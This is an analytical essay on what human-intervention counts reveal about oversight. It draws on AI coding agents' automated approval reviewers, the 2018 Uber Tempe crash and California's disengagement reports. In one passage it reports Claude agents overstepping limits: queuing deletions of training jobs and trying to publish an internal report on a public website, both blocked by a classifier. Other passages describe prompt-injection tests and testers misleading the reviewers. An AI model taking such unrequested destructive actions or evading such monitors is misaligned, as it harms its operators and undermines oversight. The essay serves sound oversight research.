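Sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions where a person answers every request. The 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use show where this number comes from:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Needed approval | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
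| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, the user would have received 720 requests instead of 3, or 240 times as many. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox setup.

The 200-fold drop is in people's chances to intervene, and their interventions may not have fallen by the same factor. If Codex users refused 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, they would have refused about 22 of the 720. With Auto-review they could refuse at most 3, so their refusals would have fallen at least sevenfold. The reviewer refused 7, and in 4 of those cases no person had to get involved. To know how often its agent proposes something unacceptable, an operator therefore has to count the reviewer's refusals as well as the user's.

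A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, whether it is the reviewer's 99% or people's 97%. OpenAI tested how often the reviewer blocks work people want done by giving it requests that staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The reviewer therefore seldom blocks such work, but the test doesn't show whether it catches requests that people would have refused.

OpenAI measured the catch rate on artificial examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent leaked data, weakened security or did something irreversible. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by certain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added deletions and data tampering, mostly because the reviewer judged those cases too minor to block. Testers also found ways to mislead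 the reviewer, and it is never shown anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, has a classifier check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In August, auto mode remained optional for customers on the Enterprise plan, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

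After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These limits also affect the count. If Anthropic doubled them, users would receive fewer prompts even though the agent attempted the same actions.

Automated approval can also leave serious mistakes out of a count of human interventions. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In another, an upload failed and Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public website instead. The classifier blocked both actions, so neither would appear in a log of users' refusals, although an operator would want to know about them.

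### Did fewer human stops mean weaker oversight?

Whether automated approval weakened oversight depends on what each user was doing before. Someone who had switched off permission checks never refused anything, so her count of human interventions could not fall, and now software at least checks the agent's actions. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow-rules, so it examines commands that nobody was examining before. But someone who read every command carefully may have been a better reviewer than the software that replaced her. Most users probably fall in between. Professional testers refused few of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, which suggests that many of these users now have better oversight.

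Anthropic's study of flagged sessions also supports this. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every lower level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This can't settle the question, mainly because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic had advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments, and still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who followed the advice would have approved actions by hand when serious damage, such as losing production data, was possible. The manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers. This explains the minor harms less well, because they can happen in almost any project.

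The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. In this example, with invented numbers of sessions, auto mode does better among flagged sessions but worse overall:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Flagging rates might well differ between the two kinds of session, since auto mode sessions can run longer and give the safety systems more actions to flag. If the systems flagged a smaller share of auto mode sessions, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions of either kind there were, so outsiders can't check the rates. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

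Using a model as the grader adds further uncertainty, because when harm is rare, a few wrong judgements can change the measured rate a lot. If the model wrongly marked 4% of the harmless manual sessions as harmful and made no such mistakes with auto mode, the true rate would be 2.4% in both groups. There is no particular reason to expect such lopsided errors, but people would need to check a sample from each group to rule them out.

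To test how well the automated reviewers resist deliberate attacks, Anthropic separately commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch.

In a harder test of the reviewer, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against Codex's model GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer. With Auto-review, 42 succeeded, so the sandbox and reviewer together prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is well below OpenAI's reported catch rates, although the attacks were different, a competitor paid for the test and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

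None of these results shows that oversight got weaker when people stopped answering prompts, and most suggest that it did not for typical users. The evidence would be stronger if a company had randomly assigned users to manual or automated approval and had people grade the results.

### How many people watch

Adding a second supervisor usually raises the intervention count, because the second supervisor catches errors the first one misses and also raises more false alarms. Suppose either of two people can stop the agent, and each catches 80% of bad actions and stops 5% of sound ones. If they make their mistakes independently, together they catch 96% of bad actions and stop almost 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 actions are bad, they intervene about 184 times and miss 4 errors. If the operator then removes one of them, interventions fall by about a third, to 125, but missed errors rise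 from 4 to 20.

Real pairs rarely work so independently. Both may overlook the same subtle error, or each may relax because the other is watching. But a second person can also keep the first attentive.

In September and October 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one. Previously, one person sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. According to the NTSB, the change removed a layer of safety and gave more work to the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

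### The Tempe crash

About five months later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with one operator on board.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

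Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to take over in the meantime. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could avoid a collision altogether. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

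The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

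A record of takeovers would not have revealed a problem that evening. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software disengaged and alerted the operator, who took control three seconds later, recorded the event and soon switched automated driving back on. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The log showed that she responded when the software alerted her, but only the camera pointing at her recorded how little she was watching the rest of the time.

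Uber's supervisors said they rarely reviewed this footage, and the company's occasional checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. More frequent checks might have found more. Operators could also report each other, but no colleague could see what an operator was doing when she was alone in a car.

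The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It listed Herzberg's actions and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

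Complacency may not be the whole explanation. Watching television while responsible for a moving car is a serious breach of the rules, and the investigators called one 26.5-second look away deliberate. We can't tell from a single crash whether she would have watched the same show in a less reliable car. But Uber needed to guard against this behaviour whatever caused it, because its software relied on her to handle the situations it could not.

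When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber restricted its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour and changed the software to brake hard in an emergency even if it could only soften the impact. Because so much changed, comparing takeovers per mile before and after the crash would be a very poor way to measure how much the software had improved.

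### Pressure not to stop the machine

A supervisor may also intervene less because she fears a reprimand for stopping the agent too often, or because each stop delays her colleagues. If this makes a needless stop twice as bad for her, and she weighs that against the harm of missing an error, she will want twice as much evidence before intervening. In the earlier table, her interventions would fall from 125 to 96 and missed errors would rise from 20 to 29. An outsider could not explain the change from the operator's written rules.

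There is little evidence that Uber put this kind of pressure on its drivers. The NTSB did not find that the company discouraged them from taking over. The operator's award was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not for letting the car drive without interruption.

An internal Uber email reported in Fortune (Sherman, 2018) complained that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February 2018 and that the cars shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles. If drivers took this complaint seriously, it probably made them take over sooner. Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, so the email's figure may also include minor damage or damage during manual driving.

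Green writes in *Death By Uber 3* that Uber removed the second operator despite warnings from some employees. If so, some staff were uneasy about how Uber ran its tests, but this doesn't mean managers told drivers to let the car carry on.

With coding agents, the pressure to approve requests may come from the work itself. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission. A developer whose employer expects the agents to keep working has a reason to approve requests quickly, even if nobody tells her to.

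Operators can also make it easier to object. After the crash, Uber allowed any employee in its self-driving division to report a safety concern about testing and ask the company to suspend it. A company that makes it easier for staff to stop the machine should expect more interventions, even if the machine is getting better.

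## What happens when operators report their own interventions?

Outsiders know how Uber supervised its drivers because federal investigators examined the company's records after a fatal crash. Usually, outsiders have only what the operator publishes. The operator decides what counts as an intervention, which miles or tasks to divide by, and how much to reveal about the people watching. It also has an interest in how the result looks.

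The main public example comes from California. From 2014 until the state changed its rules in 2026, companies testing self-driving cars there had to count their own disengagements and report them every year to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

### What California required

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, an event counted as a disengagement if a detected failure in the technology ended automated driving, or if the test driver ended it because safe operation required her to take "immediate manual control".

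The company decided which events met this definition. On the California DMV (2020) reporting form, it entered each car's disengagements and monthly miles, and one of its own representatives signed the form. The company also had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, such as the weather and traffic.

Whether a company had to report a takeover depended largely on whether safety "required" it. A driver who takes over because she feels uneasy can't know that, so someone at the company had to judge afterwards. Even the California DMV, in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations, described the rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the definition in the rule itself. Two companies could easily have interpreted the rule differently in good faith.

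The rule also left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies did not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. The rule exempted systems that cannot do all of the driving themselves (those below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation) and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. As a company moved from testing to carrying customers, its most mature driving could therefore go unreported.

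### How the reports became a ranking

The DMV repeatedly told people not to use the reports to compare companies, but journalists did, usually by dividing miles by disengagements. In February 2019, 9to5Mac reported that Apple had more disengagements than any other company testing in California. A year later, AppleInsider's *Apple greatly reduced autonomous vehicle testing in 2019* ranked Baidu first, with 0.06 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Toyota last, with 1,620. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* calls the statistic "messy" but still concludes that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers that suggested real capability.

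Some of these rankings rested on very few events. Baidu had about six disengagements in about 108,000 miles in 2019, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a third of the reported rate to twice that rate. That range is too wide to rank Baidu above or below Waymo, which had 0.08 disengagements per 1,000 miles.

Year-to-year changes could be just as uncertain. Apple's cars went from one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 to one every 145 in 2020, and Gurman and Welch (2021) wrote that this suggested better technology in those test settings. These rates are based on 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020. If disengagements happen independently, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost one time in five.

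Companies used the figures too. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. A year later, as Claims Journal reported, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Its rate had improved again, so it wasn't explaining away a bad year, although Cruise had almost caught up.

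It is hard to know how much weight investors gave the ranking. But some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion at the time, and a startup seeking money had few other public numbers to show it was catching up.

### Lower numbers from the same software

The simplest way to lower the rate is to drive on easier roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on the freeway. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it will have 55 takeovers. If the company moves 40,000 of the city miles to the freeway, it will have 19. The rate falls by almost two-thirds with the same software and the same drivers. If a company starts testing in heavy rain, its rate will probably rise, even while its software improves.

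Drivers can have a similar effect by choosing when to switch the automation on. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring a company by its disengagement rate pressures its drivers, who may hesitate to engage the system. A driver who steers through a difficult junction by hand adds neither a disengagement nor an automated mile to the record.

A company can also read the definition narrowly. Some critics complained that it was vague enough to let companies avoid reporting certain events, according to The Robot Report. For example, if a car stops for no reason and the driver takes over to avoid annoying the people behind, the company could say safety didn't require the takeover. Another company might report the same event as a failure of the technology.

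A company can also reclassify events, recording a takeover in a category that it doesn't report. Some of these categories are sensible. A driver who switches off the automation at the end of the day has learned nothing about the car. But if she takes over near roadworks because the car can't handle them, the company could fairly call it a "planned takeover" or a "failure", and only a "failure" would add to the reported count.

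Finally, a company can replay each takeover in a simulator and report only those in which the car would have hit something. Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car seems about to pass close to a pedestrian. If the simulated car passes 15 feet away with nobody taking over, it seems reasonable to leave this takeover out. But if the simulated car misses the pedestrian by an inch, the company's rule still leaves the takeover out, even though the car was driving dangerously and the driver was right to stop it.

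The simulation may not be accurate enough to establish that the car would have missed the pedestrian. If its estimate of the gap is typically off by about six inches in either direction, a predicted gap of one inch leaves a roughly 43% chance of a collision. The simulation also depends on a guess about what the pedestrian would have done.

The choice of threshold can affect the number of reported disengagements more than the quality of the driving does. Suppose a company replays 100 takeovers near pedestrians in simulation. The simulated car hits someone in 2, passes within a foot in another 8, and passes between one and three feet away in another 20. The company could defend reporting 2, 10 or 30 disengagements.

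Operators have a good reason to filter takeovers, because the raw count includes false alarms, which can outnumber the catches when the system is good. But a filter based on collisions also removes catches in which the error happened to be harmless. Similarly, a company that counted only the refused commands that would have destroyed data could leave out an agent's attempt to delete the wrong folder if somebody had backed it up.

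### Apple's two counts

In April 2017, shortly after getting its testing permit, Apple asked the California DMV to narrow the definition of a disengagement. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017), Apple wanted to count only unexpected events in which the driver had to take over to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. It wanted to exclude takeovers at roadworks, drivers' discretionary decisions to take over, and software errors that didn't affect safety.

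In a letter dated 21 December 2018 that came with its first report, and which AppleInsider quotes, Apple explained that its drivers had to take over whenever the car met a situation "beyond our currently proven abilities", such as roadworks, an approaching emergency vehicle or an unexpected object in the road. The software also handed back control whenever it detected an error. Apple reported all of these events until June 2018, but from July it reported only "Important Disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road.

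| Period | Miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement | What Apple counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 | All |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 | Important ones only |
| December 2018 to November 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 | Unclear |

The reported rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000 when the definition changed. Apple's software may also have improved that summer, but the letter doesn't show by how much, because it gives no count of important disengagements before July and no full count afterwards. If important disengagements had been as common before July as afterwards, only about 12 of the first 76,557 disengagements would have counted as important. Apple could have shown how much the new definition lowered the rate by publishing both counts for the same few months.

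Most of the press reported one disengagement every 1.1 miles, a figure that mixed the two counts. It comes from dividing the 79,754 miles that Apple drove in the 2018 reporting year by 69,510 disengagements, but Apple drove most of those miles after it had almost stopped reporting disengagements. While it was still reporting everything, it had about three per mile. By the narrower count, it would have been roughly level with Zoox, a startup that Claims Journal placed among the leaders. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) made the same point more cautiously, noting that Apple would rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds.

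The figure for 2019, one disengagement every 118 miles, is just as hard to interpret. It is a hundredfold improvement on one every 1.1 miles, and Claims Journal reported it as a rise from one mile the year before, but it is 17 times worse than one every 2,005 miles. Apple had probably changed its method again, since 52 of the 64 disengagements came from the system itself and the most common cause was an unexplained "controls discrepancy".

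The narrower definition also required companies to speculate about whether a disengagement "might have resulted" in a safety-related event. Apple had already objected to speculating about events that never occurred. In 2017, it asked the DMV to drop a proposed requirement that companies describe what would have happened without a disengagement.

### Waymo and Cruise in 2019

In the 2019 reports, Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise had 0.082. Cruise's rate came from 68 disengagements in 831,039 miles, according to The Robot Report. At Waymo's rate, Cruise would have had 63. Chance could easily produce a difference of five, so the figures are no basis for ranking one company above the other.

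The reports also gave no reason to think the companies were equally good. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in suburbs, where takeovers are usually less common. If the companies had trained their drivers identically and counted the same events, the near-tie would suggest that Cruise had the better software, because it was handling harder streets. But if Waymo's drivers were quicker to take over, or Waymo counted more of their takeovers, its software might have been better. The reports didn't contain enough information to tell which was true.

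The companies' later records were very different. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo kept expanding, and by November 2026 it had 13 operating areas across the United States and drove on freeways in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That month, California's DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The ban followed incidents in which its cars drove through construction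 zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

No figure from 2019 could have predicted events four or seven years later, after so many changes to the software. But people used disengagement rates to judge who was closest to running cars without drivers, and these cases help explain why the rates are poorly suited to that. An average over hundreds of thousands of miles contains very little information about rare situations, such as what a car does after hitting someone. It can also hide a known weakness. Apple's drivers took over at roadworks because its cars couldn't handle them, and Apple's proposed definition would have excluded those takeovers from the count. A company still has to solve that problem to run its cars without drivers.

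### Was a flawed public number better than none?

Many people in the industry thought the metric did more harm than good. In January 2020, Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in the latest year, so he was criticising a number that made his company look good. Urmson argued that the quality of the miles matters more than the rate.

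The metric may also have made testing more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble gets a worse score than one that tells them to wait. Suppose a car starts to run a red light on a public road late at night and the driver sees nobody around. If she knows her employer wants a low count, she may let the car continue, and the published rate will look better because she didn't prevent the violation.

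Claims Journal called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, which was the best argument for them. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, accepted some of the companies' objections but found others "disingenuous", because companies weren't explaining their disengagements properly. Companies that complained the numbers lacked context were partly responsible if they had left that context out of their own filings.

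Better rules might have fixed some of this. In 2019, two Californian motoring clubs asked the California DMV to make companies report disengagements more specifically and consistently, partly so that people could compare manufacturers. The DMV replied, in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for that year's regulations, that its form already required enough detail. But a standard form doesn't help much if companies disagree about which events to report.

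The filings were useful for more than ranking. Dixit and colleagues used them to study how quickly safety drivers reacted, and the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports to assess the technology's limitations. Such work depends on descriptions of individual events, which are worth publishing even if the annual rate isn't.

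### What replaced the reports

California has now abolished the requirement to file disengagement reports. The DMV published draft regulations in April 2025 and removed the requirement from a revised version that December, as Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported. It adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

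The change followed industry comments that collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting. Companies argued that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons unrelated to a failure, and the DMV agreed. The companies benefit from this argument, but the evidence from Apple supports it, since Apple's total included tens of thousands of precautionary takeovers.

Companies now report several other things:

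| New measure | When it counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car becomes stuck |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
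| Traffic violation | A police officer issues the company a notice |

Companies also report crashes and the miles they drive. Every month, they report system failures in testing in a standard format that includes the time, place and cause of each one. They had 120 days to prepare, so there is very little data yet.

The new system-failure measure still depends on the operator's judgement, because the operator has to decide whether the driver was responding to a failure or merely being cautious. It is also unclear how to classify a takeover when the software works as its designers intended but drives badly. Uber's software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path before the Tempe crash because of how Uber had designed it. If an attentive driver had taken over in time, a company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

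Hard braking is more objective because sensors can measure it without anyone deciding what it means. But a company can change this number too, since a delay before emergency braking, like Uber's, would lower it while making some crashes more likely. Police notices are harder for the company to influence because an outsider decides whether to issue them, although their number depends on how many officers are watching.

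California also now collects less information about supervisors. A rise in precautionary takeovers might mean that drivers had become more careful, or that they had noticed a change in the car before anything failed. The new rules leave these takeovers out of the routine reports, though the DMV can ask a company for more details about particular incidents.

### AI developers' own figures

AI developers have even more freedom, because they choose which intervention figures to publish as well as how to calculate them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks still needed human intervention. The figure came with an announcement that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Publishing a figure that sounds unflattering can make such a claim more believable and reassure people who worry that AI research is escaping human control.

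The figure covers only successful tasks, which makes it hard to compare over time. Suppose an agent completes 27 of 100 tasks alone, completes another 33 with help and fails the remaining 40. People intervened in 55% of the successes. The supervisors then get busier, so they help with only 13 of those 33 tasks and let the other 20 fail. The agent is the same and now completes only 40 tasks instead of 60, but the figure drops to about a third, which looks like progress.

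The meaning of "needed" also matters, because a supervisor may have rescued the task or made a suggestion that the agent could have done without. A task counts once whether she stepped in once or 30 times, so an agent could need far less help while this figure barely changed.

That month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A high share suggests a capable product. It also supports Anthropic's public argument that AI is speeding up its own development and that the world needs to prepare. Anthropic could benefit when people accept this argument, even if it sincerely believes it.

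A model might give too much credit to work by a similar model, but a constant bias can't explain most of the rise. If the true share were 10% and the rater wrongly credited Claude with leading one in six of the other projects, the result would be 25%, but the same rater should then have found far more than 1% in February. A change in the rater could explain the rise, and so could a change in how staff record their work, for instance if agents began writing the project logs. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample from both months without knowing which model did the work.

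Outsiders can check very little of this. They can run a released model on their own tasks, but not on a company's private research, and they can't see how closely its staff were watching. Public logs help somewhat. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked its users for clarification much less often than Anthropic had reported. The difference could come from different users or different ways of counting, but nobody outside Anthropic would have known about it without the public logs.

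### When a high count is useful

Operators sometimes want to report a high number of interventions. Apple attributed its high count to caution, and a company that has recently had an accident might want to show that its drivers take over readily. An AI developer may emphasise how often people correct its agents when answering regulators' questions, but how rarely they need to when selling the agents to customers.

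Rules can also reward a company for saying that its system needs supervision. California's reports covered only cars capable of doing all the driving, so a company whose system officially needed constant human supervision didn't have to report how often humans intervened. Tesla reported one 12-mile automated journey in 2019, with no disengagements, while developing its self-driving software with data from its customers' cars around the world.

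To correct for self-interest, readers therefore need to know whom the operator was trying to persuade. They can't just assume that the true number is higher than the published one.

### Favourable choices and false reports

A report can favour the company that wrote it without being false. Apple's change of definition greatly reduced its rate, but Apple told the DMV about the change, gave the date and supplied figures from both periods. Anyone who read the letter could see that the two rates weren't comparable. If Apple hadn't mentioned the change, each figure would still have been accurate under its own definition, but readers would have wrongly concluded that its cars had improved. Similarly, it isn't dishonest for a company to test on easier roads such as freeways, but it is dishonest to present the resulting drop in its rate as progress in the software.

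False reporting means omitting or altering information that a company knows it should include. In a 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about its 2023 crash, which omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. This doesn't show that Cruise or anyone else falsified disengagement figures. Investigators also had video of the crash to compare with the report. An unreported disengagement would be much harder to discover, because it leaves no injured person and usually no outside witness.

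Because an outsider usually can't tell a false number from a favourable one, more disclosure is useful even when everyone is honest. These are the details that would have prevented the misreadings above:

| What the operator would disclose | What readers could then rule out |
|---|---|
| All interventions, alongside any filtered count | A drop caused by a stricter filter |
| Old and new counts for the same period after a change of definition | A drop caused by the new definition |
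| Miles or tasks by type and difficulty | A drop caused by easier work |
| Interventions in failed and abandoned tasks | A drop caused by helping the agent less |
| When supervisors must step in, how many there are and what else they are doing | A drop caused by looser supervision |
| Actions that an automated reviewer refused | A drop caused by software replacing people |

Some of this information would be expensive to provide or commercially sensitive. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies explain the causes of each hard-braking event because people would have had to write the explanations by hand. Most of the table, though, lists information that a careful operator would already have, because an operator can't interpret its own intervention rate without knowing what its supervisors were doing.

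Even when operators disclose interventions, they choose which events to report and how to describe them. Vogt suggested in 2020 that regulators could learn more by reviewing large amounts of raw video from test cars. An outsider with a random sample of footage, or of an agent's complete logs, could apply the same definition to every company and look for moments when someone should have stepped in but didn't.

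## How can a better agent be told from a looser supervisor?

To find out whether its agent has improved, an operator has to learn something about the errors its supervisors let through. It can plant known errors and count how many the supervisors catch, or have someone recheck actions that nobody stopped. It can also compare two reviewers of the same work, replay takeovers to see whether they were necessary, or change the agent while keeping everything else the same. These methods can all mislead, but mostly in different ways, so an operator learns much more from two than from one.

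### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

Airports have planted faults for at least two decades. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags a threat, the machine immediately displays a message that the item was fictional, and she inspects the bag again without it. If she lets the bag through, the system records a miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this technology. According to the Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection*, American security officers face such images daily, and the officers' results help shape their training.

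*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether airport screeners who are better at finding fictional threats are also better at finding real ones. It analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats that a European airport showed to 728 screeners over four years, in 2.9% of bags. It then compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, and the odds of passing one rose by almost half with each standard deviation increase in the score.

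However, screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. Planted faults can therefore show that one supervisor is better than another, or that a supervisor has become worse, even if they overstate her catch rate on real errors.

The scores also rose to around 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but most stayed in use. The paper cites an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. A supervisor who learns what planted faults look like may catch nearly all of them and still miss an agent's real errors.

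Assessing one person takes many planted faults. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts a day, with faults planted in 2.9% of them, would need about seven working weeks to see 100 faults, and she might be supervising a new model by then.

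*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling the data and using a large set of threats that represent what screeners need to find. Ten developers would see 100 planted faults between them in less than four days. If they caught 80, their average catch rate would probably be between 72% and 88%, but the operator would not know which developers missed the other 20.

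In its test of 1,053 people, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a permission prompt. That method doesn't work for developers on auto-approve, who see no prompts. For them, an operator would have to plant a fault in the agent's work, such as a software test that no longer checks anything, and remove it before anyone relied on it. This would be worth the trouble because Anthropic interprets frequent interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, and planted faults would show how much those users notice.

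Operators can test automated reviewers in the same way. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to test the software that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the software, Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Keeping some faults secret guards against a reviewer catching them only because they are familiar. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that the rate could differ in ordinary use because Apollo designed the attacks to find the software's weaknesses.

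Planted faults also raise the intervention count. If 29 of 1,000 prompts contain planted faults and the supervisor catches 80% of them, the count includes about 23 extra interventions. The operator should subtract these before comparing months.

### From the catch rate to the error rate

Once an operator has measured the catch rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f, it can work backwards from the intervention rate, I, to the agent's error rate, e. Solving the earlier formula, I = e·h + (1 − e)·f, for e gives

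e = (I − f) / (h − f).

The share of an agent's actions that are bad can be estimated from the intervention rate. The estimate is the intervention rate minus the rate expected with a perfect agent, divided by the difference between the supervisor's probability of stopping a bad action and its probability of stopping a sound one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

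The careful supervisor's interventions fell to 39 per 1,000 actions, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If planted faults show that she still catches 80% of bad actions, the formula puts the agent's error rate at about 2.5%, and the agent has improved a great deal. If she now catches only 20%, the error rate is 10%, and the agent is no better than before.

The formula gives much less useful answers for Claude Code, whose users refuse 3% of permission prompts. The nearest available catch rate is the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate:

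| Assumed false-alarm rate | Error rate given by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 2% | about 9% |
| 3% | 0% |
| 4% | −10%, which is impossible |

The answers vary so much because the testers' catch rate was only about 11 points above any plausible false-alarm rate. The formula divides by this difference, which magnifies any error in f. Raising f from 2% to 3% changes the answer from one bad request in 11 to none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability when researchers apply this correction to AI models that grade other models. If a supervisor were equally likely to stop bad and sound actions, her interventions would contain no information about the agent, and the formula would divide by zero.

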